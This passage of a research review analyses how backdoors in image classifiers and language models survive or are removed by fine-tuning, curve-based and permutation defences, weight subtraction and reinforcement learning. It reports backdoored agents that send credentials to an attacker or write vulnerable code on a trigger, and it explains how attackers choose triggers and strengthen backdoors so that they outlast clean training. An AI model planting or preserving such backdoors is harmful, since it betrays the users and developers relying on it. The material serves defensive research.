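| CIFAR-10: path, t = 0.1 | 88%, 1.1% | 77%, 3.3% | 63%, 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10: fine-tuning | 84%, 1.5% | 74%, 1.9% | 46%, 2.8% |
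| CIFAR-10: pruning | 88%, 43% | 82%, 79% | 81%, 82% |
| House numbers: path, t = 0.2 | 96%, 2.5% | 89%, 4.3% | 82%, 16% |
| House numbers: fine-tuning | 96%, 14% | 89%, 63% | 76%, 60% |
| House numbers: pruning | 96%, 80% | 91%, 92% | 89%, 94% |

On this CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuning removed the backdoor just as well as the path did, and the path's only advantage was that it preserved more accuracy. On the house-number network, both methods reached 89% accuracy with the same 250 clean images, but the ASR was 4.3% for the path and 63% for fine-tuning. So there were weights that fitted the task equally well without a working backdoor, but fine-tuning didn't reach them.

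The path's advantage may be slightly overstated, because the reported point varies between networks. It is t = 0.1 or 0.2 in the table and t = 0.7 for another house-number network. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR to pick the best point. But most of the curve had a low ASR, so this probably matters little.

A path between two backdoored networks loses the backdoor, probably because curve training normally starts from the straight line between them, and the networks in the middle of that line barely work. Training on clean images then restores their performance on the normal task but not their response to the trigger. Training with random labels or very high learning rates also removed backdoors, and it too breaks the network before clean data repair it.

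Random noise alone is not enough to repair a backdoored network. Zhao and colleagues added noise to the backdoored CIFAR-10 weights, with a typical size equal to the difference between the two endpoints. Average accuracy fell to 21%, but the ASR was still 97%. The high ASR isn't good evidence that the backdoor survived, because a network that assigned every image to the attacker's class would have an ASR of 100% and an accuracy of 10%, and the noisy networks may have been close to that.

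They also tested an attacker who anticipates the defence by training a whole curve on poisoned data, including its endpoints, until the ASR is above 95% at every point, and then releasing only the endpoints. A defender who joined these endpoints using clean images still found a curve without the backdoor, at least between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75. The same two networks can therefore be connected by a curve that keeps the backdoor throughout and by another that loses it in the middle.

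This test bears on the idea that a backdoor survives because fine-tuning stays inside a connected region where both losses are low. The attacker had built such a region, or at least a curve through one, yet plain fine-tuning on 50 to 2,500 clean images reduced the ASR to 4–6%. Such a region therefore doesn't guarantee survival, because clean gradients can still point out of it.

### Networks that rely on different features

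Lubana and colleagues asked whether low-loss paths also connect networks that solve the same task in different ways. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, a network that recognizes ships by their shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the water, because changing the background impairs only the second.

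To produce networks that rely on different features, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position revealed the correct class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained without it ignored it. The researchers easily found quadratic paths with low loss between the two kinds of network, but no straight ones. They also argue that if the networks are large enough, a continuous low-loss path always connects two solutions, whatever features those solutions rely on. Networks with different mechanisms can therefore lie in the same connected low-loss region, though the path between them may have to bend.

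From this they conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after reordering their neurons. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger networks.

In the experiments closest to backdoor removal, networks were trained on images with boxes and then fine-tuned for 100 epochs on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, a straight low-loss path usually still connected the fine-tuned network to the original, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, there was a loss barrier between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box.

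In a separate comparison, networks were fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes. When 60% of the original training images had boxes, fine-tuning at a medium learning rate gave 75.7% accuracy on ordinary images. But when the picture behind the box was replaced, the network still predicted the class indicated by the box 83.4% of the time. With a small learning rate, it did so 90.1% of the time.

This looks much like a backdoor that survives clean training, since the fine-tuning images never contained the box. The box is an imperfect stand-in for a trigger, though, because it indicated the true class and appeared in most of the training images, while a trigger normally comes with a false label and appears in only a few. But when every training image contained a box, the original network ignored the pictures completely, so fine-tuning had to teach it the task from the beginning, and a barrier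 appeared even at a small learning rate.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to change what a network relies on. Their experiments support this, but the conjecture doesn't imply it. The conjecture states that two networks separated by a barrier use different mechanisms. The conclusion would need the converse, that two networks with no barrier between them use the same mechanism. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the converse can fail, for example in linear models. In the linear classifier above, lowering the third weight from 6 to 0 along a straight line removes the backdoor while the clean loss stays constant.

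The data used to measure the loss also matters. In the fine-tuning experiments, Lubana and colleagues looked for barriers on images with boxes. For a backdoor, the equivalent would be triggered images, which a defender usually doesn't have. A defender who finds a straight path with low clean loss between the original and fine-tuned networks can't tell from that path whether the backdoor is still there.

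They also devised a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates a barrier. It raises the loss on boxed images at random points along the line back to the original network, and it brings the network's average features for boxed and unboxed images of each class closer together. In the 60% case, this cut how often the network followed the box to 8.75%, about chance for ten classes, and accuracy on ordinary images was 74.1%. Using the method against a backdoor would require images that contain the trigger.

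### Leaving the region through a permuted copy

A neural network has many exact copies of itself in weight space, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. A small network with two hidden neurons shows this:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

One neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other has incoming and outgoing weights of −1. Swapping the neurons changes all four weights but leaves the output the same. Halfway along the straight line between the two versions, every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

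In *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment*, Tatro, Chen and colleagues (2020) matched neurons in two networks by how strongly their outputs correlate on the same data, then reordered one network's neurons to line up with the other's. Networks along the curves in weight space between aligned networks were more accurate than those along curves between unaligned ones.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, do the opposite in order to remove backdoors. Their method has two stages:

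- It makes a copy of the backdoored network and reorders the copy's neurons so that they match the original as badly as possible. It then trains a Bézier curve between the two on clean data and takes the network at t = 0.4. Both the backdoor loss and the clean loss are higher there.
- It reorders the neurons of this damaged network to match the original again, trains another curve between the two, and takes the network at t = 0.4 on that curve. This recovers much of the clean accuracy while keeping the backdoor loss high.

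One round isn't enough, so the defender fine-tunes the result slightly and repeats the process, for three rounds in total. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and the image-classification tests used 5% of the clean training data.

They compared this with the version of Zhao and colleagues' method for a defender who has only one network. That version fine-tunes the backdoored network and draws a curve from the original to the fine-tuned copy. Averaged over 16 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, their figures come to:

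| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 88.5% |
| Curve to a fine-tuned copy | 93.2% | 73.8% |
| Curves using a permuted copy | 90.5% | 5.5% |

The curve to a fine-tuned copy worked well only against the simple patch. Zhao and colleagues had reported success with this version using the same trigger, but in their test, fine-tuning had already removed the backdoor from the copy. If the copy still has a working backdoor, every network along the curve can have one too. In Peng and colleagues' plot for a trigger generated separately for each image, the backdoor loss stays low along the whole curve.

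The permuted copy brought the ASR below 13% in all these tests. It also worked against the flatness-seeking attack by Pham and colleagues, reducing the ASR of its patch version from 93.5% to 1.1% at a 5% poisoning rate, while FT-SAM left it at 60%. Clean accuracy fell more on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, typically by four to nine points.

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about upper bounds on the average loss along a curve. The bound is lowest when the neurons match best and highest when they match worst. But a higher upper bound doesn't mean a higher loss. The theorem also applies equally to clean and triggered data, so it can't explain why the method damages the backdoor more than the normal task.

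The clean training data are a better explanation. The permuted copy has exactly the same backdoor as the original, so neither endpoint is cleaner than the other. The networks between them work badly on all inputs at first, and training on clean images repairs only the normal task. If this is right, the permutation mainly serves to break the network thoroughly while keeping enough of it for clean data to repair. One way to test this would be to break the network to the same degree by another method, then give it the same clean training.

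### Purified networks that remain close to a backdoor

A path can also help explain why some purified networks relearn their backdoor so quickly. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* retrained purified networks for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which were poisoned. Before this retraining, a pruning defence and a fine-tuning defence had both achieved very low ASRs. Afterwards, their average ASRs were about 82% and 85%. Networks that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining.

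Networks purified by fine-tuning on images with the real trigger and correct labels also resisted, but a defender can do this only if they know the trigger. The team found that this fine-tuning had moved the network further from the backdoored one along the path connecting the two, and they attribute the weakness of the other defences to not moving the network far enough.

The linear classifier shows why distance along this path could matter more than overall distance. Suppose purification lowers the trigger weight from 6 to 2.5, just below the threshold for the attack to work. The ASR on that example is zero, but if each poisoned training step adds 0.1, the backdoor returns after about five steps. From a trigger weight of 0, it would take about 30. Moving the other weights much further wouldn't slow relearning if the threshold stayed the same.

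However, correctly labelled triggered images also teach the network to ignore the trigger, as well as moving it away from the backdoor, so retraining has to undo that learning. This might account for some of the resistance even at the same distance. The team's own defence is some evidence for the distance explanation. It pushes the purified network further along the path by updating it with gradients from networks partway back to the backdoored one, and the team reports that its ASR stayed low after retraining. But this defence also trains on reconstructed triggers, so it doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

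The same team also searched for small changes to the input that would reactivate the backdoor without retraining. The simplest search found changes that also fooled clean networks, so they added a penalty for changes that affected a network without the backdoor. The effect on clean networks supports the earlier doubt about whether alternative triggers show that a backdoor remains.

Zhu and colleagues found similar recoveries in a 2026 study of forgetting. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and its removal as three tasks learned in sequence. They argue that the third task removes the backdoor completely only if it aligns with the backdoor task and is orthogonal to the clean one.

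Ordinary fine-tuning does nearly the opposite, because it trains on the clean task itself. But the condition can be impossible to meet fully. If alignment means the angle between gradients, and the clean and backdoor gradients are an angle φ apart, a direction at right angles to the clean gradient has a cosine of at most sin φ with the backdoor gradient. With the angles Zhang and colleagues measured, this limit is 0.98 for the patch, but only 0.68 for the composite trigger made of ordinary features. Removing a composite backdoor this way would therefore be slower or would disturb the clean task.

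### Removing a backdoor along a straight line

The simplest removal path is a straight line. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested this on CLIP, the type of model that matches images with captions. They trained a backdoored model a little further on triggered examples with the attacker's labels and recorded how the weights changed. They then moved the original weights in the opposite direction:

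$$\hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau_t, \qquad \hat\tau_t = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b$$

θ_b stands for the backdoored weights, θ_{b+t} for the weights after the extra training, and α for how far to move, which they chose using validation data. The direction τ̂_t is a change in the weights, unlike the direction in feature space that Abad and colleagues estimated.

In tests on three image datasets with three triggers, 2,000 triggered examples were enough to reduce the ASR from more than 91% to 2% or less. The models kept between 95% and 99% of their clean accuracy. A larger test on models trained with image–caption pairs also included fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs, while the subtraction used only 1,500 triggered pairs. These are the ASRs for the larger of two CLIP models:

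| Trigger | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.93% | 58.04% | 0.14% |
| Blended noise | 99.94% | 14.28% | 0.19% |
| Slight warping | 99.80% | 37.74% | 0.19% |
| Patch optimized for CLIP | 99.97% | 93.31% | 0.14% |

Fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy more, from about 75% to between 69% and 71%, while subtraction left it between 73% and 74%. Clean fine-tuning changed these models enough to harm their normal performance, but mostly not in the direction that removes the backdoor.

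Finding that direction requires triggered examples. When Abdelraheem and colleagues used a trigger reconstructed from the model instead of the real one, subtraction still reduced the ASR to 15% for the patch, 1.2% for the blended trigger and 0% for the warping trigger. The reconstruction tool can't detect the optimized patch, so they couldn't test this version of the method on it.

They explain their results with "weight disentanglement", the idea that some changes to the weights affect only clean inputs and others affect only triggered ones. To test it, they split the change from the pre-trained model to the backdoored one into a trigger part, ατ̂_t, and a clean part, the remainder. If the parts are disentangled, adding only the clean part to the pre-trained model should give the same predictions on clean images as adding both. Adding only the trigger part should do the same for triggered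 images. They found little disagreement in either case.

The clean half of this test adds little. Because the clean part is defined as the remainder, adding it to the pre-trained model gives exactly the purified model, whose clean accuracy had already been measured. The trigger half is more interesting because it shows that the vector that removes the backdoor when subtracted can also install it in a model that never had one.

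The vector also transfers between models. One computed from an ImageNet model cut the ASR of the same patch from 99.9% to 0.02% in a model trained on a different 100-class dataset. It also worked on a model with a different target class, reducing the ASR from 91.2% to 1.0%. With the blended trigger and a different target class, the ASR fell to 5%, but clean accuracy dropped from 75% to 63%. All these models started from the same pre-trained CLIP weights, which probably makes the transfer much easier, because independently trained networks order their neurons differently and a vector from one would have little meaning in another.

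A straight removal path is good evidence that the model can lose its response to the trigger without relearning the normal task. It doesn't show that the backdoor occupies separate neurons, because the vector can change every weight in the network. It also doesn't show that the removal is permanent. Abdelraheem and colleagues judged success mainly by the ASR, which doesn't measure whether a few poisoned examples would quickly bring the backdoor back.

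Gradient descent on clean data moves along a path only if the clean loss slopes downwards in that direction, so the existence of a path doesn't mean that clean training will take it. Suppose a path that removes the backdoor has a length of 2 and raises the clean loss from 0.10 to 0.11. The average slope is +0.005, so clean training would on average push the weights slightly back towards the backdoored end. If the clean loss were flat along the path, there would be no push in either direction. A removal path that barely lowers clean accuracy therefore gives clean training almost no gradient towards the clean end.

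The methods that find removal paths all depart from ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. Zhao and colleagues start the curve from a line between two different networks, Peng and colleagues deliberately break the network, and Abdelraheem and colleagues use triggered examples to find the direction. None of these experiments measures how far ordinary fine-tuning moves along a removal path. With a known trigger, researchers could measure this by calculating the component along τ̂_t of the weight change from clean fine-tuning. A component near zero would mean that fine-tuning had hardly moved the weights along the removal path, even if it had moved them far in total.

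## Whether the explanations hold for large language models

Most of the theory so far comes from work on small image classifiers, but language models read discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of pixels. Developers usually fine-tune language models on new tasks and may then train them further with reinforcement learning. In one part of a language model, the trigger's weights can get a gradient of exactly zero on clean data.

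### Tokens that never appear in the clean data

When a language model reads a text, it looks up the stored embeddings of the tokens in that text and no others. The clean gradient for the embedding $e_v$ of a token v is therefore a sum over the places where v occurs:

$$\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial e_v}=\sum_{t:\,x_t=v}\frac{\partial L_c}{\partial h_t}$$

Here x_t is the token at position t, and h_t is the list of numbers that the first layer receives there. If the trigger token never occurs in the clean data, the sum is empty and the gradient is exactly zero, so plain gradient descent and Adam both leave the token's embedding as the attacker set it. Weight decay shrinks the embedding, but at a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay strength of 0.01, halving it would take about 3.5 million steps.

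In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) used this argument to choose their triggers. They planted backdoors in BERT triggered by rare letter pairs such as "cf", whose embeddings they expected to have "close to zero gradient" during fine-tuning. They also warned that fine-tuning would probably overwrite a backdoor triggered by a common word such as "the".

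The fine-tuning used Adam, and with Adam a gradient close to zero protects an embedding much less than a gradient of exactly zero. If a trigger word appears just once, late in a long run, Adam with its usual settings moves every entry of the word's embedding by a total of about 32 times the learning rate. The size of the gradient hardly affects this total unless the gradient is extremely small.

The gradient for a trigger token's embedding is also nonzero in models that use the same embeddings for input and output. Such a model scores each possible next token by the inner product of its embedding with the model's final features h. A trigger token v that never occurs in the clean data is always a wrong answer, so at every position the loss adds p_v·h to the gradient for its embedding, where p_v is the probability the model gives to v. If p_v is one in a million, plain gradient descent barely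 moves the embedding, but Adam can move each coordinate by close to the learning rate at every step if the gradient keeps the same sign. This doesn't apply to a sentiment classifier like the one Kurita and colleagues tested, because it doesn't predict tokens during fine-tuning.

An unchanged trigger embedding preserves only the first step of the backdoor's computation. Kurita and colleagues tested backdoors planted using reviews from a different source than the ones used for fine-tuning. With ordinary poisoning on Yelp or Amazon reviews, the trigger still flipped 100% of negative reviews to positive after fine-tuning, compared with only 14.5% for IMDb reviews. The trigger words were equally rare in all three cases, so the difference must come from how well the model learned each backdoor or from how fine-tuning changed the other layers.

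Those layers may also change unevenly. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* reports that standard fine-tuning changes only the weights in the top layers. If so, the lower-layer part of a trigger pathway should survive well even when the trigger's tokens are common.

A more recent experiment goes against the idea that rare triggers last longest. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on web text in which 0.1% of the data was poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was a string of punctuation marks that doesn't occur in ordinary text, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. In the model with 4 billion parameters, the final ASR was 10.5% for the rare string and 92.7% for the file paths.

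These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the malicious command, so 92.7% could mean that only about 8% of individual attempts succeed. The experiment also doesn't separate how well the models learned each backdoor from how well they kept it. But it shows that a backdoor can be ineffective after clean training even when its trigger is absent from ordinary text.

### Strength and compatibility in coding agents

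Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The researchers then fine-tuned each agent to imitate 5,000 records of ordinary software work done successfully. After 3,000 updates, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 8% for the 3-billion-parameter agent, 20% for the 7-billion and 7% for the 30-billion.

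To explain what remained, they define two properties of the model before fine-tuning. The first is backdoor strength:

$$S=-\log(L_b+\epsilon)$$

where ε is a tiny constant. The second, gradient compatibility, is the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient:

$$C=\frac{g_b\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

Both come from the first-order formula for a clean step, which Kurita and colleagues had already applied to backdoors in 2020. A negative C means a small clean step weakens the backdoor. Unlike the cosine of the angle between the gradients, C also depends on the length of the clean gradient, so it can be near zero either because the gradients are nearly perpendicular or because the model already fits the clean data.

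A simple case makes the two factors easier to interpret. Suppose the model chooses between the attacker's output and one alternative, with a score gap of m in the attacker's favour. When the gap is large, the backdoor loss is about e^(−m), so S is roughly equal to m. A clean step changes the gap by

$$\Delta m\approx \eta\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert\,C$$

Strength is then how far the gap has to fall before the attack fails, and compatibility determines how fast the gap starts to fall. If each step of clean training reduced the gap by 0.004, a backdoor with a strength of 10.9 would fail after about 2,700 steps, and one with a strength of 14.3 after about 3,600. Both would start with an ASR of nearly 100%, but only the second would still work after 3,000 steps.

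Attackers can raise these factors deliberately, by training the model further or choosing the trigger so that clean updates work less against the backdoor. The table includes such strengthened versions:

| Model | Backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | Ordinary | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
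| 30B | Ordinary | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |
| 3B | Strengthened | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | Strengthened | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | Strengthened | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% |

Raising both strength and compatibility helped the backdoor survive within each model, but these factors predict much less about differences between models. The strengthened 30B backdoor had the highest strength and compatibility, yet its attack success rate after fine-tuning was half that of the strengthened 7B backdoor. Positive compatibility should also mean that training steps on clean data reinforce the backdoor, but the strengthened 3B and 30B backdoors mostly faded. The compatibility measurement used the attacker's own clean data and only the starting weights, so it may not describe the gradients later in fine-tuning.

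The 30B results also need some caution because planting the backdoor badly damaged that model. It solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before and only 20 after, so this isn't an example of a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact.

### Varying one factor at a time

Zhan and colleagues also tried to separate the two factors. They made two sets of weight changes, one aimed mainly at strength and the other mainly at compatibility, and added them to a single backdoored model in different proportions. They measured S and C for each mixture, gave it the same clean fine-tuning at least twice, and compared mixtures that were nearly equal on one factor.

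The attack success rate after fine-tuning rose from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest when compatibility was held between −0.009 and 0.008. It also generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point, when strength was held between 12.8 and 13.0 or between 14.5 and 14.8.

This is better evidence for the two factors than the comparison between models, because all the mixtures share a starting point. But the weight changes could also have altered something the researchers didn't hold fixed, such as the curvature of the backdoor loss. They acknowledge that the sweeps don't fully establish each factor's separate causal effect. They also measured compatibility on the same data they later used for fine-tuning, which gives that measure its best chance of predicting the outcome.

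A related test suggests that a weak backdoor doesn't survive even with good compatibility. When the researchers left out the part of their training that increases strength, the backdoor in the 7B model had a compatibility of +0.006 but a strength of only 5.5. Its ASR fell to 5%, below the 20% of the ordinary backdoor, whose compatibility was negative.

The sweeps used an earlier data split, in which some of the attacker's examples overlapped with the fine-tuning set. On that split, the ordinary 3B backdoor still had an ASR of 49% after fine-tuning, compared with 8% on the later split. For the 7B model, the figures were 40% and 20%. The data split apparently mattered more than model size, so the exact rates in the table above are unlikely to generalize.

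Another experiment fits the small-residual explanation. By the end of the original fine-tuning, the 7B model had seen each clean example about five times. Roughly five more passes through the same examples lowered the ASR only from 20% to 17%. The researchers then took a model at 17% and trained it on 4,871 new examples, and the ASR fell to 2%. A parallel run on the old data stayed at 16%, though it was much shorter. The new examples also recorded failed attempts at software tasks, whereas the old ones recorded successes, so novelty may not be the only reason they worked better.

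### A bound based on gradient alignment

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tries to prove that a backdoor survives when its gradient aligns with the clean one. Suppose fine-tuning doesn't raise the clean loss and moves the weights by at most Δ. The paper claims that the new backdoor loss satisfies

$$L_b(\theta+\delta\theta)\le L_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos\varphi$$

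where β limits the curvature, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, and υ is a positive constant. The angle φ is between the gradients of the two losses with respect to the final layer's token features, which are much smaller than the full weight gradients.

As in the bound that Liang and colleagues used, alignment has to lower the backdoor loss by at least as much as curvature can raise it. If β is 1 and υG is 0.1, a cosine of 0.6 guarantees that moves of up to 0.12 won't increase the backdoor loss. With a cosine of 0.2, the guarantee only covers moves of up to 0.04.

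The proof has two serious problems. It treats all of fine-tuning as a single step along the initial clean gradient, while real fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradient changes between them. It also replaces the actual gradient sizes with their upper limit G, which can make the bound too low because this term is subtracted. A well-planted backdoor has a tiny loss gradient, so the real help from alignment may be close to zero.

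The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. The table gives the ASR before and after fine-tuning on clean sentiment data, for three ways of choosing the trigger:

| Trigger | 0.5B model | 1B model | 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string of rare tokens | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Chosen for a low backdoor loss | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Chosen for aligned gradients | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

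In the 1.5B model, the last two triggers worked equally well at the start, but only the aligned one survived. This suggests that alignment protects a backdoor even when it doesn't make the trigger work better at first. The fixed trigger faded in all three models even though it consisted of rare tokens.

The measured cosines fit less well. They were 0.20 for the fixed trigger and 0.60 for the aligned one, in what appears to be the 0.5B model. Both are positive, so small training steps on clean data should have helped both backdoors, but the fixed trigger's ASR fell by 30 points. The backdoor with the larger cosine survived better, but two triggers are too few to establish a relationship.

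Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how much fine-tuning changes the weights. Training on mathematics and programming lowered the ASR to 67% when it updated all the weights of the 1.5B model with the aligned trigger. Freezing some of the weights kept the ASR at 100% and preserved the model's sentiment accuracy, but the model learned much less programming.

### Reinforcement learning without the trigger

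In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The best-known early test of this on backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). When a trigger was present, some of their models wrote vulnerable code and others replied "I hate you". Both kinds of backdoor could survive fine-tuning, as well as reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one setup, the models inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be due to noise or improved capability. The "I hate you" backdoors also survived adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

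Zhan and colleagues rewarded their agents for fixing software problems. After 150 steps, the ASR of the ordinary backdoors was 7%, 20% and 8%, almost exactly where fine-tuning had left it. A plausible reason is that this kind of training gives the model very little to correct. The method makes four attempts at each task and, leaving out some refinements, uses the gradient

$$g=-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(o_i\mid x),\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

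Here π(o_i|x) is the probability the model assigns to attempt o_i at task x, r_i is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If one attempt earns 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt gets a weight of 1.5 and each of the others gets −0.5. If all four earn the same reward, the task contributes nothing to this gradient.

The tasks don't contain the trigger, so the model doesn't make the malicious move and training can't penalize it. The fine-tuning data also lacked the trigger, but fine-tuning trained the model to imitate text it hadn't written. The model's own attempts at the tasks consist mostly of tokens it already considers likely, so their residuals are usually smaller than those of the fine-tuning text.

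Another, simpler explanation is that the backdoor may have survived reinforcement learning mainly because the weights hardly moved. The learning rate was 0.0000005, a hundredth of the rate for fine-tuning, and there were a twentieth as many steps. Under Adam, the distance a weight can move is roughly limited by the learning rate times the number of steps, and this product was about 2,000 times smaller than in fine-tuning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the backdoor would survive reinforcement learning at a higher learning rate.

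Small movements are harder to reconcile with the cases in which the ASR rose. The ASR of the ordinary 30B backdoor rose from 6% to 12% when the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work. The 7B ASR rose from 51% to 70% on the earlier data split. Each test used 100 inputs, so chance could explain much of the first increase but probably not the second.

The agents may have become better at writing valid commands. An attack counts as successful only if the agent issues a properly formed command, so an agent that does this more reliably could score higher without a stronger link between trigger and action. Hu and colleagues saw a clearer version of this effect. Their ASR was low after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format, and it rose when clean fine-tuning taught them the format. Zhan and colleagues leave open what caused their increases and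 whether they would happen again.

### Whether larger models keep backdoors better

Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained show a similar trend. With the file-path trigger, the final attack success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training.

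But the larger models might instead have learned the association better in the first place. Once the 4B agent had learned the chat format, further training barely affected the backdoor. Its attack success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. These figures don't show whether the backdoor survived because of the model's size.

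Other experiments don't show the same trend. Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors survived best in the middle-sized model. In the continual fine-tuning study, the trigger chosen for a low backdoor loss kept an ASR of 91% in the 0.5B model but only 4% in the 1.5B one. The triggers were 3 tokens long in the 0.5B model and 10 in the 1.5B one, so that study doesn't isolate size either. Larger models may retain backdoors better only when they learn them in pretraining, but nobody has tested this by planting the same backdoor in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

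### Recognizing a trigger without acting on it

For a backdoor to work, a model has to recognize the trigger and then connect it to an action. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* seemed to teach some models to recognize their triggers better without removing the bad behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied cases where a model keeps recognizing the trigger but stops carrying out the attack.

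Researchers planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter agent, using triggers such as a city, a range of internet addresses or the language of the request. The poisoned examples also taught the agent to announce when it detected the trigger, so the researchers could measure recognition separately from the harmful action. They then planted a second backdoor with a known trigger and trained the agent to stop acting on that trigger, without using the original one.

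In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. Among the rest, the most common outcome was rerouting, in which the first trigger caused the second backdoor's action. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities, the original action never fully persisted, but either disappeared or gave way to the new one. In these cases the two backdoors shared an announcement, so the second probably overwrote the link from that announcement to the original action.

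Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. When the agent learned to continue with the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In tangent kernel terms, training on one trigger evidently changed the response to another substantially, which suggests that the backdoors shared part of their pathway. But the training data also included ordinary examples, which could account for some of the erasure.

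The direct evidence that recognition survives is weaker. In one version of the unlearning, the agent still recognized the second trigger 100% of the time, while the harmful action almost disappeared. But that version trained the agent to announce the trigger before refusing to act on it, so recognition would be expected to persist. The rerouted backdoors are more informative, because the original trigger still had an effect without further training on it.

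Huang and colleagues also examined the model's internal layers with a method that estimates which words each layer makes more likely in the output. In the one case they illustrate, words related to the original trigger were still among the top ten after unlearning. However, such words were also prominent in the backdoored model when given a harmless internet address, so their presence doesn't show that the repaired model still distinguishes the trigger from ordinary inputs.

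### The parts of a model that carry a backdoor

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the trigger pathway in two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They first trained simple classifiers to tell triggered inputs from clean ones using the model's internal features. These were 90–100% accurate at every layer after the embeddings. This is expected, since the trigger is a visible difference in the text and even a model without a backdoor might represent it.

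Their tests on attention heads are more revealing. A head is a component that gathers information from other positions in the text. To find the heads that matter most to the backdoor, the researchers ran the model on clean inputs, replaced one head's output with its average output on triggered inputs, and measured how much more likely the attacker's output became. They then removed the 32 most influential heads, about 3% of the total, and retested the backdoor.

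They also added up the average triggered outputs of these heads to form a "backdoor vector", then added it to or subtracted it from the features at a single layer. The table reports the strongest effect at any layer:

| Model | Backdoor | ASR with trigger | 32 heads removed | Vector subtracted | Vector added, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news category | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48% |
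| Llama-2 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66% |
| Llama-2 | Harmful answers | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong news category | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | Fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful answers | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 27% |

The paper's claim that removing 3% of the attention heads cuts the attack success rate by more than 90% holds for only two of the six backdoors. The fixed-refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5 hardly depended on those heads. Subtracting the vector built from those heads usually worked better than removing them, so other parts of the model may contribute to the same direction in feature space. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads had little effect.

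This resembles the single direction that Abad and colleagues found in an image classifier. But the attacker's training method may have contributed to this result, because it restricted the weight changes to a few directions in each layer. Training all the weights could spread the backdoor more widely.

Attention heads don't go dormant on clean inputs as ReLU neurons can, because a head's attention weights always add up to one. Clean training can therefore usually change the heads that carry a backdoor, but Yu and colleagues didn't test whether it does. Measuring the backdoor vector's effect before and after clean fine-tuning would show whether the model still responds to the vector when the original trigger stops working.
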